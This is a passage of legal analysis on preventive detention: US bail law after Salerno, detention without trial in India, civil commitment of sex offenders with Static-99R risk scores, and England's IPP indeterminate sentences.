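- whether it applies only to people who acted with a guilty state of mind
- whether it serves retribution or deterrence
- whether the conduct it covers is already a crime.

Locking people up plainly restrains them, and it is the usual punishment for serious crime. A court that gave these facts much weight might have decided *Salerno* differently. The Supreme Court's approach makes it easier to justify confinement outside the criminal process. In *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), the Court also classified the commitment of sexually violent predators as civil.

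Whether the state may detain someone is separate from what procedure it owes him. For procedure, American courts usually turn to *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which a man had lost his disability benefits without a hearing beforehand. The Court weighed three things:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake, and how far extra safeguards would reduce it
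- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

Eldridge lost, because the Court thought that written medical reports were fairly reliable and that he could have a full hearing later.

A bail hearing differs from the disability-benefits decision in *Mathews* because jail harms a person far more than a delayed payment, and forecasts of violence are much less reliable than medical reports on a present disability. *Salerno* cites *Mathews* only once and does not apply its three-part test, which would have raised a problem about the value of extra safeguards. Safeguards such as live witnesses can correct mistakes about what a defendant has done, but they cannot change the base rate of violence among people like him, so the prediction may still be wrong most of the time even after a scrupulous hearing.

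In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), four justices also applied the *Mathews* test to detention without charge. The military was holding an American citizen as an enemy combatant, and the four concluded that he was entitled to know the factual basis for his detention and to contest it before a neutral decision-maker.

### Mayson's parity argument

Neither *Salerno* nor the Act explains why an arrested person should be easier to detain than anyone else. Mayson, in *Dangerous Defendants* (2018), argues that he should not be. She imagines a state that uses criminal records to assess the risk of everyone who visits its motor vehicle office, and briefly jails those with at least a 16% chance of arrest in the next six months. Most people would find this outrageous, but 16% is roughly the rate of new arrests in the group that one Florida bail instrument labels high risk. Mayson asks why that figure should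 justify jailing a defendant if it cannot justify jailing a driver. Her "parity principle" is that the state has no more authority to restrain a defendant than an equally dangerous person who faces no charge. The principle covers only restraint meant to prevent new, unrelated crimes. Defendants are more likely than other people to disrupt their own trials, so the state can have special reasons to stop them from fleeing or threatening witnesses.

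The figures she collected show how low the risk can be even in the top group:

| Instrument | Outcome | Period | Rate in the highest-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal PTRA | Any new arrest | Before trial | 10% |
| Public Safety Assessment | Any new arrest | Before trial, up to six months | 23% |
| Public Safety Assessment | Arrest for violence | Before trial, up to six months | 8.6% |
| COMPAS | Any new arrest | Six months | 42.1% |
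| COMPAS | Arrest for violence | Six months | 8% |

If 8.6% of people with the highest score would be arrested for violence, about 91 of every 100 would not. By Kaplan's formula, detaining everyone with that score makes sense only if wrongly releasing someone is more than ten times as bad as wrongly detaining someone. The true risk may be somewhat higher, because researchers can observe new crimes only among defendants whom judges released.

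Mayson accepts that a charge is evidence of danger, but she is comparing people whose risk is equal after all the evidence, including the charge, is considered. Treating the charge as a further sign of danger would count it twice, much as Loomis's arrests were counted twice against him.

Others argue that a defendant has probably done something wrong, and so has a weaker claim to be left alone. The legal scholar Albert Alschuler suggested that detention may be justified if the best available evidence shows that a defendant has abused his freedom by committing a serious crime. Mayson objects that this relies on guilt that hasn't been proved, and that fewer than 70% of felony arrests lead to conviction. Defenders of the idea would also have to specify which crimes count and how strong the proof must be.

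Larry Laudan and Ronald Allen argue instead that once the state has a dangerous man in custody, it is directly responsible for what he does if it lets him go. Mayson answers with the example of a nurse who leaves quarantine after working with Ebola patients and assaults someone at home a week later. The state released her, but nobody would blame it for the assault, because it had no right to keep her any longer. Laudan and Allen therefore assume that the state has the authority to detain, which is what they need to show.

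The practical replies are stronger. An arrest alerts the state to someone who may be dangerous, at a moment when he is easy to hold. His detention can also last only as long as the case, whereas a programme for jailing drivers might keep growing. Mayson says that large databases will soon make dangerous people outside jail almost as easy to find, and that criminal cases can drag on for years. Her objections are partly convincing. A state could write a fixed time limit into any detention law, but frightened legislators would find it harder to extend a limit that comes with the trial.

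Some also argue that detention leaves guilty defendants no worse off, because courts deduct the time they were detained from their sentences. Mayson estimates that this could be true of only about 6% of defendants, since most never receive a prison sentence.

Her principle would still allow the state to detain a defendant whenever it could justly detain an equally dangerous stranger, which she suggests requires at least a substantial risk of serious violence within six months. The principle is also compatible with either releasing defendants or jailing equally dangerous drivers, so someone who accepts *Salerno* could choose to jail the drivers. Its force as an argument against detention depends on how confident the reader is that jailing them would be wrong. That confidence is strong when the risk is 16% and much weaker if a driver has just bought a gun and named the person he means to shoot.

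### What detention does to defendants

People jailed before trial differ from those whom judges release, so simply comparing the two groups would give a misleading estimate of detention's effects. In a 2018 study of Philadelphia and Miami-Dade County, the economists Will Dobbie, Jacob Goldin and Crystal Yang instead compared defendants assigned to different bail judges. Courts assign these judges almost at random, and some judges release more people than others. If two judges see similar defendants and one releases ten more in every hundred, any later difference between their defendants should come from those ten extra releases.

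Release within three days of the bail hearing raised a defendant's chance of having a job in the formal economy three to four years later by about 9 percentage points. It also reduced his chance of conviction by about 14 points, mostly because fewer defendants pleaded guilty. A jailed defendant has a strong reason to accept a plea if it lets him go home. Mayson reports a similar finding from Houston, where she and two colleagues estimated that about 17% of the detained misdemeanour defendants who pleaded guilty would not have been convicted if they had been free.

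Released defendants were about 19 percentage points more likely to be arrested again before their cases ended, so detention prevented some crime in the short run. After their cases ended, they were about 12 percentage points less likely to be arrested. Over two years, the researchers found no detectable net effect. Under *Salerno*, only the first effect counts as the state's interest, and the case for detention looks weaker when later arrests are counted too.

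These estimates apply to defendants about whom judges disagree. They provide little evidence about a man like Salerno, whom nearly any judge would have detained, or about petty offenders whom nearly any judge would release. They also come from two places that relied heavily on money bail.

### Judges compared with an algorithm

Also in 2018, Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues examined whether judges were detaining the right people. They trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, using the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. It predicted whether a defendant would fail to appear in court, because New York law did not let judges consider dangerousness when they set bail.

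Nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court, so the researchers began with defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour was on record. They had the algorithm choose which of these defendants to jail until it matched the detention rate of stricter judges, then compared the results. The stricter judges had not been choosing the riskiest defendants to jail. Across the city, judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated most likely to miss court, and 56% of those released did not appear.

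In a simulation, the algorithm could have cut missed appearances by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no more missed appearances. The second figure suggests that many of the people in jail did not need to be there, even by the system's own standard.

Both figures are upper estimates. The simulation assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released ones with the same records, although judges see things in court that no record contains. Missing a hearing is also far less serious than violence, and easier to predict because it is much more common. Most importantly, nobody used the algorithm to decide real cases. Virginia's judges often disregarded the scores they received at sentencing, and New York's judges might have disregarded the algorithm's predictions too.

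### American bail law in 2026

The federal Act still works as described, but it now covers more charges than the list Rehnquist called "the most serious of crimes". Most people in American jails before trial, however, never had the kind of hearing he praised. Mayson wrote that about half a million people were in jail awaiting trial on any given day, and that nearly all of them could have gone home by paying a sum of money. The safeguards that persuaded the Court in *Salerno* do not help someone who is in jail because they cannot pay $500.

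The states have moved in different directions. Illinois abolished money bail in September 2023. To detain a defendant there, prosecutors must now show by clear and convincing evidence that he poses a real threat that no release conditions can deal with, and that he very probably committed the offence. This standard is close to what Alschuler wanted, and it resolves some of Mayson's questions about which crimes and what proof. In November 2025 Texas voters approved a constitutional amendment that requires judges to deny bail for certain violent and sexual offences if prosecutors prove that release would be unsafe or that the defendant would deliberately fail to appear. In August 2025 President Trump ordered officials to identify places that had largely ended cash bail, so that the government could consider withholding federal money from them.

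The two sides of the bail debate disagree more about money bail than about jailing people based on predictions. Illinois and Texas both now allow judges to jail an unconvicted person openly because he is dangerous, which hardly any American court could do before 1970.

### Detention without charge in India

Defendants detained as in *Salerno* await a trial that will end their pretrial detention, but India's Constitution allows detention with no trial in prospect. Article 22 gives arrested people the right to consult a lawyer and to see a magistrate within 24 hours, but denies both rights to anyone held under a preventive detention law. Officials must still tell these detainees the grounds for their detention as soon as they can and give them an early chance to object, though they may withhold facts if they think disclosure would harm the public interest. Officials generally cannot hold such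 detainees for more than three months unless an advisory board of people qualified to be High Court judges finds sufficient cause.

Under the Jammu and Kashmir Public Safety Act of 1978, a district magistrate, who is an administrator and not a judge, can order a person's detention to stop them from acting against public order or the security of the state. Detention can last up to one year on public order grounds and two years on security grounds. The magistrate needs only to be satisfied that detention is necessary. Courts check whether the magistrate followed the procedure and had relevant grounds, but they do not usually decide for themselves whether the person is dangerous.

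Such broad terms can cover people who threaten nobody. In 2020 officials used the Act against Omar Abdullah, a former chief minister of the region. In their dossier, police cited his success in persuading people to vote despite militants' calls for a boycott as evidence of his influence. The government revoked the detention order some weeks later.

Indian courts have limited preventive detention by reviewing the grounds for it. Since the 1960s the Supreme Court has distinguished public order from ordinary law and order, so a fight between two neighbours, for example, is not enough to justify detention. In *Rekha v. State of Tamil Nadu* (2011) it held that officials may not use preventive detention where the ordinary criminal law can deal with the problem. High Court rulings in 2026 require a "live and proximate" link between a person's past conduct and the act that officials fear. An old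 police case or a list of former associates does not meet this requirement unless something connects it to what the person is likely to do now.

The Supreme Court gave the reason for this rule in *Sama Aruna v. State of Telangana* (2017), where officials had detained a man largely because of incidents from about a decade earlier. It held that detention based on stale incidents is punishment without trial. This test for separating prevention from punishment is more demanding than Rehnquist's, because the court examines the evidence behind each order as well as the purpose of the statute. If the only facts against a man are old, the court infers that officials are punishing him for them.

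The rule still does not require the feared act to be probable. A man who threw stones at the police last month has a recent record that bears on public order, even if most people with the same record never do it again. He also has to petition the High Court from custody, so he may serve much of a one-year order before the judges find there was no good reason for it.

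## Civil commitment of sexually violent offenders

Many US states use civil commitment, which states originally developed for people with serious mental illness, to confine certain sex offenders largely because of old crimes. A man may have finished his sentence when the state asks a jury to keep him in a secure facility, offering the same crimes as evidence of what he will do next. US courts do not regard this confinement as punishment. India's Supreme Court, by contrast, calls detention punishment without trial if officials base it on old incidents alone.

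### Disorder plus danger

An ordinary commitment requires findings that a person is both mentally ill and dangerous. In *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975), Florida had kept Kenneth Donaldson in a mental hospital for nearly fifteen years although he was not dangerous. The Supreme Court held that a state may not go on confining a harmless person merely because he is ill. In *Addington*, the Court chose the clear and convincing standard of proof partly because it feared that jurors might otherwise commit someone over a few isolated instances of odd behaviour.

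The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992) that danger without mental illness is not enough for commitment either. Louisiana had charged Terry Foucha with aggravated burglary and illegally firing a gun. A judge found him not guilty by reason of insanity and sent him to a psychiatric hospital. Four years later, a hospital panel reported that he had shown no sign of mental illness since he arrived. A doctor thought that drugs had probably caused a temporary psychosis. But Foucha had been in several fights at the hospital, and he had an antisocial personality, which the doctor did not consider a mental disease. The doctor would not "feel comfortable in certifying" that he was safe. Louisiana law required Foucha to prove that he was not dangerous, which he could not do.

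The Court ruled in his favour by five votes to four. A state may hold someone acquitted by reason of insanity for longer than he could have spent in prison for the same act, but only while he is both ill and dangerous. In a footnote, Justice Byron White wrote that he was confident no authority existed for holding a convicted man with a fixed sentence indefinitely on the ground that he was likely to commit other crimes. But Washington State had passed a law in 1990 that came close to allowing this, and Kansas followed in 1994.

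### How an SVP law works

To commit someone under Kansas's Sexually Violent Predator Act, the state must show a qualifying offence, a "mental abnormality" or personality disorder, and a likelihood of further sexual violence. The offence is usually a conviction, but the Act also covers people who were charged and then found unfit for trial or not guilty because of insanity. Justice Clarence Thomas described the original procedure in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997):

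1. The prison notifies the local prosecutor 60 days before the person's expected release.
2. The prosecutor has 45 days to decide whether to petition for commitment.
3. If a judge finds probable cause, the person goes to a secure facility for evaluation.
4. At a trial, the state must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. It pays for a lawyer and an expert examination if the person cannot.
5. If the state wins, its social services department holds him until he is "safe to be at large".
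6. The court reviews the case every year, and he may petition for release at any time.

Kansas must therefore meet the standard of proof that the justices in *Addington* had doubted any state could meet. But it has to prove only that a man is "likely" to offend, and the Act gave no figure for that likelihood. Washington's statute defines "likely" as more probable than not, while California's Supreme Court has accepted a serious and well-founded risk that may be below 50%.

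The definition of a mental abnormality is also loose. The term means a condition, present from birth or acquired later, that affects a person's emotions or will and predisposes him to commit sexually violent offences. A psychiatrist might have little evidence of such a condition except the predisposition itself. Kansas's legislators created the category for people who, in their view, had no mental disease that would justify ordinary commitment. The Act's preamble says that such people generally have "anti-social personality features", which sounds much like the diagnosis that had not justified keeping Foucha in hospital.

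### Kansas v. Hendricks

Leroy Hendricks was the first person Kansas committed under the Act. He had served nearly ten years for taking indecent liberties with two 13-year-old boys, and his record of sexual offences involving children went back to 1955. In 1965 a state psychiatric hospital discharged him as safe, and soon afterwards he assaulted two more children. He told the jury that he could not control the urge to molest children when he was stressed, and that the only sure way to stop was "to die". He agreed with the state doctor's diagnosis of paedophilia.

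Few cases leave less doubt about the prediction. The Kansas Supreme Court still struck down the Act, ruling that a mental abnormality was not a mental illness. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision five to four, with Justice Sandra Day O'Connor joining the four justices who had dissented in *Foucha*.

Thomas, writing for the majority, held that the words "mental illness" had no special constitutional importance. Legislatures had long given their own legal definitions to medical terms, such as insanity. A disorder was enough if it made it "difficult, if not impossible" for a person to control his dangerous behaviour. In Thomas's view, this limited commitment to people who were dangerous beyond their control and left other dangerous people to the criminal courts.

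Hendricks also argued that Kansas was punishing him twice for the same crimes. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument, looking for a purpose other than punishment much as it had in *Salerno*. Thomas wrote that the purpose was not retribution, because Kansas used the old crimes only as evidence and could commit people whom no court had convicted. He wrote that it was not deterrence either, because the threat of confinement is unlikely to deter people who cannot control themselves. He described the confinement as "only potentially indefinite", since the state had to prove its case again each year.

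The treatment Kansas offered was harder to defend. The state court had called it "all but nonexistent". Thomas replied that a state may confine a dangerous person whom nobody can treat, just as it may quarantine someone with an incurable infection. He added that Kansas now reported giving committed people about 31 hours of treatment a week. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, agreed that Hendricks's condition could justify commitment. But he thought the commitment looked like punishment, because Kansas believed the condition was treatable and had waited until Hendricks's prison term was ending to offer treatment. Kansas could point out that Hendricks had refused one treatment programme and abandoned another, and that its legislature thought treatment in prison rarely worked. Even so, if Kansas mainly wanted to make him less dangerous, it had good reason to try treating him during the ten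 years it already held him.

*Hendricks* may also affect other groups. *A population at risk* (2002), an article in the *California Law Review*, argues that the Court broadened the disorder requirement without tightening the dangerousness requirement, and examines whether states might now commit people who abuse drugs or alcohol. Thomas's reasoning about control does not depend on the crime being sexual. A heroin addict who robs shops to pay for the drug could also be described as dangerous and unable to control himself.

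### What "serious difficulty" adds to a prediction

Unlike Hendricks, Michael Crane had not admitted that he could not control himself. In 1993 Crane exposed himself to an attendant at a tanning salon. Half an hour later he went into a video shop, waited until he was the only customer, grabbed the clerk by the neck and threatened to rape her. Kansas's experts diagnosed exhibitionism and antisocial personality disorder. They agreed that he still had some control over his behaviour, which one of them described as partly wilful and partly uncontrollable. A jury still found that he met the Act's definition.

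In *Kansas v. Crane* (2002), Crane argued that the state had to prove he was completely unable to control himself, while Kansas argued that it did not have to prove anything about control, according to FindLaw's *The Supreme Court's Decision in Kansas v. Crane*. The U.S. Supreme Court took a position between the two, by seven votes to two. Justice Breyer, writing for the majority, required "proof of serious difficulty in controlling behavior", sufficient to distinguish the person from "the dangerous but typical recidivist". He cited an estimate that 40% to 60% of male prisoners could be diagnosed with antisocial personality disorder. If that diagnosis were enough for commitment, a state could consider committing about half the men in its prisons.

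In principle, this finding is separate from the prediction. Suppose two men each have a 40% chance of committing another rape. One plans his attacks and expects to get away with them. The other dreads his urges and avoids places where he might act on them, but sometimes gives in anyway. They are equally dangerous, but only the second has serious difficulty controlling himself.

Telling the two men apart is much harder, since psychiatrists have no accepted measure of self-control. The American Psychiatric Association wrote that the line between an irresistible impulse and one that a person does not resist is probably no sharper than the line between twilight and dusk. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting in *Crane*, imagined a judge telling jurors to commit a man only if he was "42% unable" to control his penchant for sexual violence. He also described a man with "a will of steel" who has the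 delusion that every woman he meets is inviting his advances, and who is therefore dangerous even though he can control himself. Breyer replied in general terms that the Court had not usually distinguished between disorders of will, emotion and understanding, but it is unclear how a jury should apply his test to such a man.

The evidence of poor control is also often the same as the evidence of risk: a man went to prison for a sexual offence and then committed another. If that proves serious difficulty in controlling behaviour, most repeat offenders have that difficulty, and the requirement no longer distinguishes people who can be committed from typical recidivists. The requirement distinguishes them better if the state must offer different evidence, such as crimes committed where arrest was nearly certain, or sincere attempts to stop that failed.

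Officials did not expect much to change. In the Los Angeles Times' *High Court Tightens Rules for Confining Sex Offenders*, Kansas's attorney general called the test "workable", and a spokeswoman for California's attorney general said the state's existing rule "pretty much meets" it. The law-review comment *Construing Crane* argues that courts should take the test more seriously and require a separate finding on control. Under its proposal, experts would describe a man's self-control without saying whether he meets the legal test, and judges would tell jurors that there is no accepted way to measure self-control. This would stop experts from presenting a legal judgment as a medical one, but jurors would still have to decide how much difficulty with self-control counts as serious.

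### Responsible for one crime, unable to prevent the next

Kansas punished Hendricks in 1984 as responsible for his crimes, then confined him ten years later because he could not control the urges behind them. Critics such as the legal scholar Stephen Morse have long objected to this combination. They argue that if Hendricks could not control his urges, he did not deserve his full prison sentence, and if he could, he was an ordinary criminal who had already served it.

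Earlier laws often offered treatment in place of a sentence. Kansas Attorney General Carla Stovall listed this as one of three ways that states had dealt with sexual offenders, during oral argument in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Kansas v. Leroy Hendricks*. The others were ordinary punishment and the new kind of law, which usually adds commitment after punishment.

Defenders can answer that control is a matter of degree. The insanity defence is narrow, and in many states it excuses only people who did not understand what they were doing or that it was wrong. *Crane* requires serious difficulty in controlling behaviour, not a complete inability to do so. A man may find it very hard to stop and still be capable of stopping, so he can, without outright contradiction, deserve punishment for a crime and also be likely to repeat it. But difficulty serious enough to justify indefinite confinement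 should also have been a reason for a shorter sentence, and the Kansas Act allows commitment whether or not he received one.

Thomas relied partly on timing, since a conviction concerns a man's state of mind when he committed the crime, whereas commitment depends on his condition now. Both findings could easily be true of someone who developed dementia in prison. They are harder to reconcile in Hendricks's case, because he had the same disorder throughout and his earlier crimes were much of the evidence for it.

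Another defence of commitment does not depend on responsibility. A health authority can quarantine a traveller without asking whether he was to blame for catching the disease, and on this view a state can restrain a dangerous man on the same basis. But this reasoning has no obvious place for a control requirement. It would equally justify detaining a professional robber at the end of his sentence, whom *Foucha* and *Crane* require the state to release.

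A better reason for the requirement is that the criminal law works partly by threat. The threat of prison may still deter the robber after his release. If a man would offend even with a police officer watching, the threat is useless and the state may have no milder way to stop him. Poor control could therefore matter to whether the state may restrain him, even if he was responsible for his past crimes. This reasoning sets a demanding test, which Crane might not have met, because he waited until the shop was empty and so showed that he could delay acting when there were witnesses.

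### Static-99R and its changing norms

At a commitment trial, the evidence that a man is likely to reoffend usually includes an actuarial score. The most common instrument has been Static-99, which its developers revised in 2009 as Static-99R. An evaluator can score nearly all of it from official records:

| Item | Points in Static-99R |
|---|---|
| Age at release | 1 if under 35; 0 if 35 to 39; −1 if 40 to 59; −3 if 60 or over |
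| Never lived with a partner for two years | 1 |
| Convicted of non-sexual violence along with the latest sexual offence | 1 |
| Earlier conviction for non-sexual violence | 1 |
| Earlier charges or convictions for sexual offences | 0 to 3 |
| Four or more earlier sentencing dates | 1 |
| Any conviction for a sexual offence without contact | 1 |
| Any victim outside the family | 1 |
| Any victim who was a stranger | 1 |
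| Any male victim | 1 |

Totals range from −3 to 12. The score does not include treatment, so almost nothing lowers a committed man's score except aging. This makes it a poor guide at an annual review, where the court is supposed to decide whether he has changed.

An evaluator turns the total into a probability by looking up how often men with that score reoffended in a set of samples called the norms. The original norms came from men released largely in the 1970s in Canada and Britain. *Alice In Actuarial-Land* (Sreenivasan, Weinberger and colleagues, 2010) describes how the developers found that these rates did not hold in newer samples. Sexual reoffending had fallen in Canada and the United States, and men over 50 reoffended less than the old table implied. The developers therefore adjusted the points for age and published new norms.

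The new norms gave several rates for each score. Some came from routine samples of prisoners and others from men whom officials had selected for treatment or as high-risk cases. Sreenivasan and colleagues illustrate the difference with an imaginary 62-year-old, Mr X, who has committed several violent rapes and admits to 20 victims. He has spent seven years in a secure hospital, completed its treatment programme and developed severe diabetic nerve pain. He scores 7 on Static-99 but only 4 on Static-99R, which deducts more for age.

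| Norm group | Share with Mr X's score who reoffended sexually within five years |
|---|---|
| Routine prison samples | 8.7% |
| Selected for treatment | 12.3% |
| All selected samples together | 15.4% |
| Selected as high risk and high need | 20.1% |

Suppose a judge thinks that wrongly releasing Mr X would be six times as bad as wrongly confining him. By Kaplan's formula, she should confine him if his risk is above about 14%. She would therefore release him if the expert used the routine norms and confine him if the expert used the high-risk norms, even though the facts about him are the same. Where the law requires a risk above 50%, none of these figures is high enough, since even the ten-year rate in the high-risk group is only 29.6%. The original Static-99 norms had put his risk at 39% within five years and 45% within ten. An expert who added something for crimes that never led to a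 charge could then have argued that his risk was above 50%.

The revision can also change who reaches a trial. Virginia's statute requires prison officials to score sexual offenders and refer those above a threshold for a clinical evaluation. If a state set that threshold at 5, it would refer Mr X under the old instrument but not under the new one.

The developers advised evaluators to use professional judgment about where a man falls in the range of rates. For Mr X, that judgment could more than double the estimate. The state's decision to seek commitment is evidence of higher risk, and so a reason to use the high-risk norms, only if officials noticed something predictive that the score leaves out. Otherwise, an evaluator who uses those norms for that reason is counting the decision to seek commitment as evidence for commitment. The high-risk norms also include men released from a Massachusetts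 hospital between 1959 and 1984, although the developers had replaced the original norms partly because those were out of date.

Sreenivasan and colleagues want clinicians to have more influence, partly because they fear that a score may understate how dangerous a man like Mr X is. Their criticism of the norms is convincing, but their remedy is doubtful. A 2009 review of sex-offender studies by Karl Hanson and Kelly Morton-Bourgon found that unstructured professional judgment predicted sexual reoffending clearly less well than instruments designed to predict it.

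### How well the score worked in Texas

Most earlier research on Static-99 used scores from trained researchers. *Field validity of the STATIC-99 and MnSOST-R among sex offenders* (Boccaccini, Murrie and colleagues, 2009) tested the original Static-99 as used by parole officers and mental health staff in Texas to screen prisoners for possible commitment. The researchers followed 1,928 men for an average of nearly five years after they left prison without being committed.

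The instrument had an AUC of 0.71 for sexual reoffending in the samples used to develop it. In Texas, its AUC was 0.58 for violent sexual offences and 0.60 for all sexual offences. A man's age at release predicted violent sexual offences better than his total score did, with an AUC of 0.64. A second instrument, from Minnesota, predicted violent sexual offences no better than chance.

Several things may have lowered these figures. Texas had committed 43 of the highest-scoring men, which removed them from the sample, and the researchers could count only arrests in Texas. Supervision may also have prevented some crimes. The AUC for violent sexual offences was 0.62 among men released without supervision, compared with 0.55 among supervised men. Scoring was also less consistent in practice than in research. In a separate group of 30 committed Texans, two experts working for the same side had an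 agreement coefficient of 0.61, while the median in research studies was 0.90. Courts have no reason to discount this inconsistency, because the scores they see come from ordinary practice.

Only 51 of the 1,928 men, or 2.6%, were arrested for a violent sexual offence. At that base rate, if a test correctly classified 70% of dangerous men and 70% of harmless ones, only about 6% of the men it classified as dangerous would actually be dangerous. Some offences never lead to an arrest, but the true rate of offending would have to be many times higher before a positive result meant that a man was more likely than not to offend.

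### Evaluators and jurors

Nearly all evaluators in commitment cases use actuarial instruments, and the scores are closely related to their opinions about whom to commit, according to research that Boccaccini and colleagues cite. In Texas, men who went further in the commitment process also had higher average Static-99 scores: 2.6 for those who went no further than the first screening, 4.3 for those who had a full evaluation but no trial, and 5.9 for those who went to trial. Officials may have relied on the score, or they may have reacted to the same criminal records used to calculate it.

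Experts on opposite sides of a case agreed about Static-99 scores roughly as well as experts on the same side did. On the Minnesota instrument, the agreement coefficient fell from 0.68 for experts on the same side to between 0.38 and 0.48 for experts on opposite sides. Static-99's simple items may leave an expert less room to favour the side that hired him, though he can still choose which norms to apply.

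Sreenivasan and colleagues worry that percentages make a forecast look more precise to jurors than it is, but jurors may pay less attention to the percentages than this worry assumes. In a 2014 study, Murrie, Boccaccini and two colleagues surveyed people who had served on Texas commitment juries. About half considered even a 1% chance of reoffending enough to make someone "likely" to reoffend. For a juror who thinks that, it makes no difference whether the estimate is 8.7% or 20.1%, and the legal requirement of likelihood excludes hardly anyone.

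### How many people are held and released

These laws spread quickly after *Hendricks*. In January 2002, states held about 1,200 people under them, according to a *New York Times* count reported in Psychiatric News. By 2006, more than 3,646 people had been detained or committed, according to *Construing Crane*. By 2009, twenty states and the federal government had such laws. Only about 250 committed people had been released by 2007. These figures suggest that release was rare, despite the annual reviews that Thomas had emphasised. They do not give any one person's chance of eventual release, because some of the others had arrived recently or were still awaiting trial.

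Treatment can make release harder to obtain as well as easier. A man who hides his past offences appears uncooperative, but if he discloses them, he may give the state new evidence against him. Mr X's therapists would count his admission of 20 victims as progress, but it could alarm a jury.

At the time of Boccaccini and colleagues' study, Texas was the only state that committed people as outpatients, with satellite tracking, compulsory treatment and polygraph tests. None of those committed had been arrested for a new violent sexual offence by then, although some had gone back to prison for breaking the programme's rules. The group was too small and too closely watched to show how its members would have behaved unsupervised. But a court that has to consider milder measures needs to know how men behave under supervision in the community, and a state cannot learn this if it keeps them all in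 locked facilities.

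## Indeterminate sentences for public protection

American states with SVP laws decide whether a man is too dangerous to release as his prison term ends. England and Wales tried deciding at the start. From 2005 to 2012, judges there could impose imprisonment for public protection (IPP), an indeterminate sentence with two parts. The offender first served a tariff, the minimum term set as punishment. After that he stayed in prison until the Parole Board, which decides on the release of such prisoners, was satisfied that he was safe. Ministers had expected about 900 people to receive the sentence. More than 8,000 did, according to Mayhew, in *Who should be released first from Britain's overcrowded prisons?*

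### How the law presumed danger

The Court of Appeal's *R v Davis and Others* (2026) sets out the rules from the Criminal Justice Act 2003. An offender could receive an IPP only for a "serious" offence, meaning a listed violent or sexual crime with a maximum sentence of ten years or more. The judge then had to decide whether he posed a significant risk of causing death or serious injury by committing another listed offence. The 153 listed offences ranged from manslaughter to assault causing actual bodily harm, which can involve only bruising.

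If an adult already had a conviction for an offence on the list, the judge had to assume that he was dangerous unless that would be unreasonable. Once the judge found an offender dangerous, he had to impose an IPP, or a life sentence if the crime was serious enough. A man who robbed someone in the street and had an old conviction for a minor assault would therefore get something close to life imprisonment unless the judge found it unreasonable to assume he was dangerous. Few people with one such conviction go on to kill or badly injure anyone, so the assumption was probably wrong about most of the people it covered.

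The Court of Appeal tried to soften the rule within months. In *R v Lang* (2005) it told judges that a significant risk was more than a mere possibility and had to be "noteworthy, of considerable amount or importance", though it gave no percentage. It added that applying the presumption would usually be unreasonable unless the facts showed a significant risk anyway, so the presumption had little effect. But a year later, in *R v Johnson*, the court observed that an offender who had never hurt anyone might just have been lucky. It also said that it would not normally interfere with a judge who had applied the right principles. Judges kept wide discretion to find people dangerous, and offenders had little chance of a successful appeal.

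Parliament loosened the law from 14 July 2008, removing the presumption and letting judges choose another sentence even for a dangerous offender. One alternative was an extended sentence, which combines a fixed term in custody with a longer period of supervision. An IPP now also required either a tariff of at least two years or an earlier conviction for one of a shorter list of crimes. The Court of Appeal's *James Knights and The Queen* records that Knights received his IPP, with a minimum term of eight months, on 26 June 2008, eighteen days before the change.

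Parliament abolished the IPP sentence in December 2012, but only for new cases. A man given an IPP for robbery in 2007 still had no release date, even though someone sentenced for the same kind of robbery in 2013 did. According to The Justice Gap, Lord McNally, the government's spokesman in the House of Lords, had called the position of the existing prisoners "a time-bomb".

### Proving safety from inside a prison

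After the tariff, the Parole Board may release an IPP prisoner only if it is satisfied that protecting the public no longer requires his confinement. Nobody formally bears a burden of proof, but doubt counts against the prisoner. Suppose the evidence suggests that a man's risk of serious violence is somewhere between 5% and 25%, and the Board would tolerate 10%. He would have a good chance of release if the state had to prove that he was too dangerous, but he stays in prison because the Board has to be satisfied that he is safe.

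Nicholas Bidar was 21 when he went to prison in 2009 for a string of robberies and for using a gun to resist arrest. His eight-year minimum term ended in 2017. Nation.Cymru's *More than 800 prisoners still serving indefinite IPP sentences* reports that he begged the Board to free him at a public hearing in 2024, but it refused because it was "not satisfied" that his release would be safe. The 2012 Act that abolished the IPP let ministers change this release test, but they never did.

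Prisoners usually tried to show that they had become safer by completing courses, for example on controlling violence, but the prisons did not have enough places. Brett James, Nicholas Wells and Jeffrey Lee had tariffs of two years or less, and all three served their tariffs without taking the courses the Board expected. In 2009 the House of Lords held that the Justice Secretary had failed in his duty to provide for such prisoners but that their detention was still lawful. The European Court of Human Rights disagreed in *James, Wells and Lee v. the United Kingdom* (2012), holding that their detention after the tariff was arbitrary for as long as they had no real opportunity to take suitable courses. It did not condemn the IPP itself, since a state may detain someone to protect the public if it also gives him a fair chance to become safe.

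Casemine's *Haney & Ors R (on the application of)* summarises four later claims by IPP and life-sentence prisoners who said the state had not helped them progress in time for release at the end of their tariffs. The UK Supreme Court held in 2014 that the state owed them a reasonable opportunity to reform, but that the remedy for denying it was compensation, not release.

Leroy Douglas stole a phone in a street robbery in 2005. He received a minimum term of two and a half years but served more than twenty. UKNIP's *Man jailed for 20 years after stealing friend's Nokia phone* reports that he completed 36 courses and that, according to his family, officials moved him between more than 30 prisons, interrupting the programmes he was taking to show that his risk had fallen.

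Release does not end the sentence either. The former prisoner remains on licence until the Parole Board or the law ends the licence, and officials can enforce its conditions by recalling him to prison. Solicitors Journal's *Hanson v Parole Board* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a High Court judge ruled that the Board may not limit oral hearings about ending a licence to exceptional cases.

### Niki Haycock

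Niki Haycock was 27 when a part-time judge in Hull gave him an IPP sentence in April 2006. The Law Gazette gives his minimum term as 30 months. He had admitted controlling his partner's prostitution for gain and assaulting her twice. Both were addicted to heroin. According to Rozenberg's *Flaw in the IPP system* (2026), the judge found that Haycock had rationed her drugs, intimidated her and hit her when he thought it necessary. He already had 27 convictions for 70 offences.

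The offences were serious, but the judge had no power to impose an IPP for them. The maximum sentence was seven years for controlling prostitution and five for each assault, but the Act required an offence that carried at least ten. Neither the prosecution nor the defence seems to have pointed this out. Haycock says his barrister told him he had no grounds for appeal.

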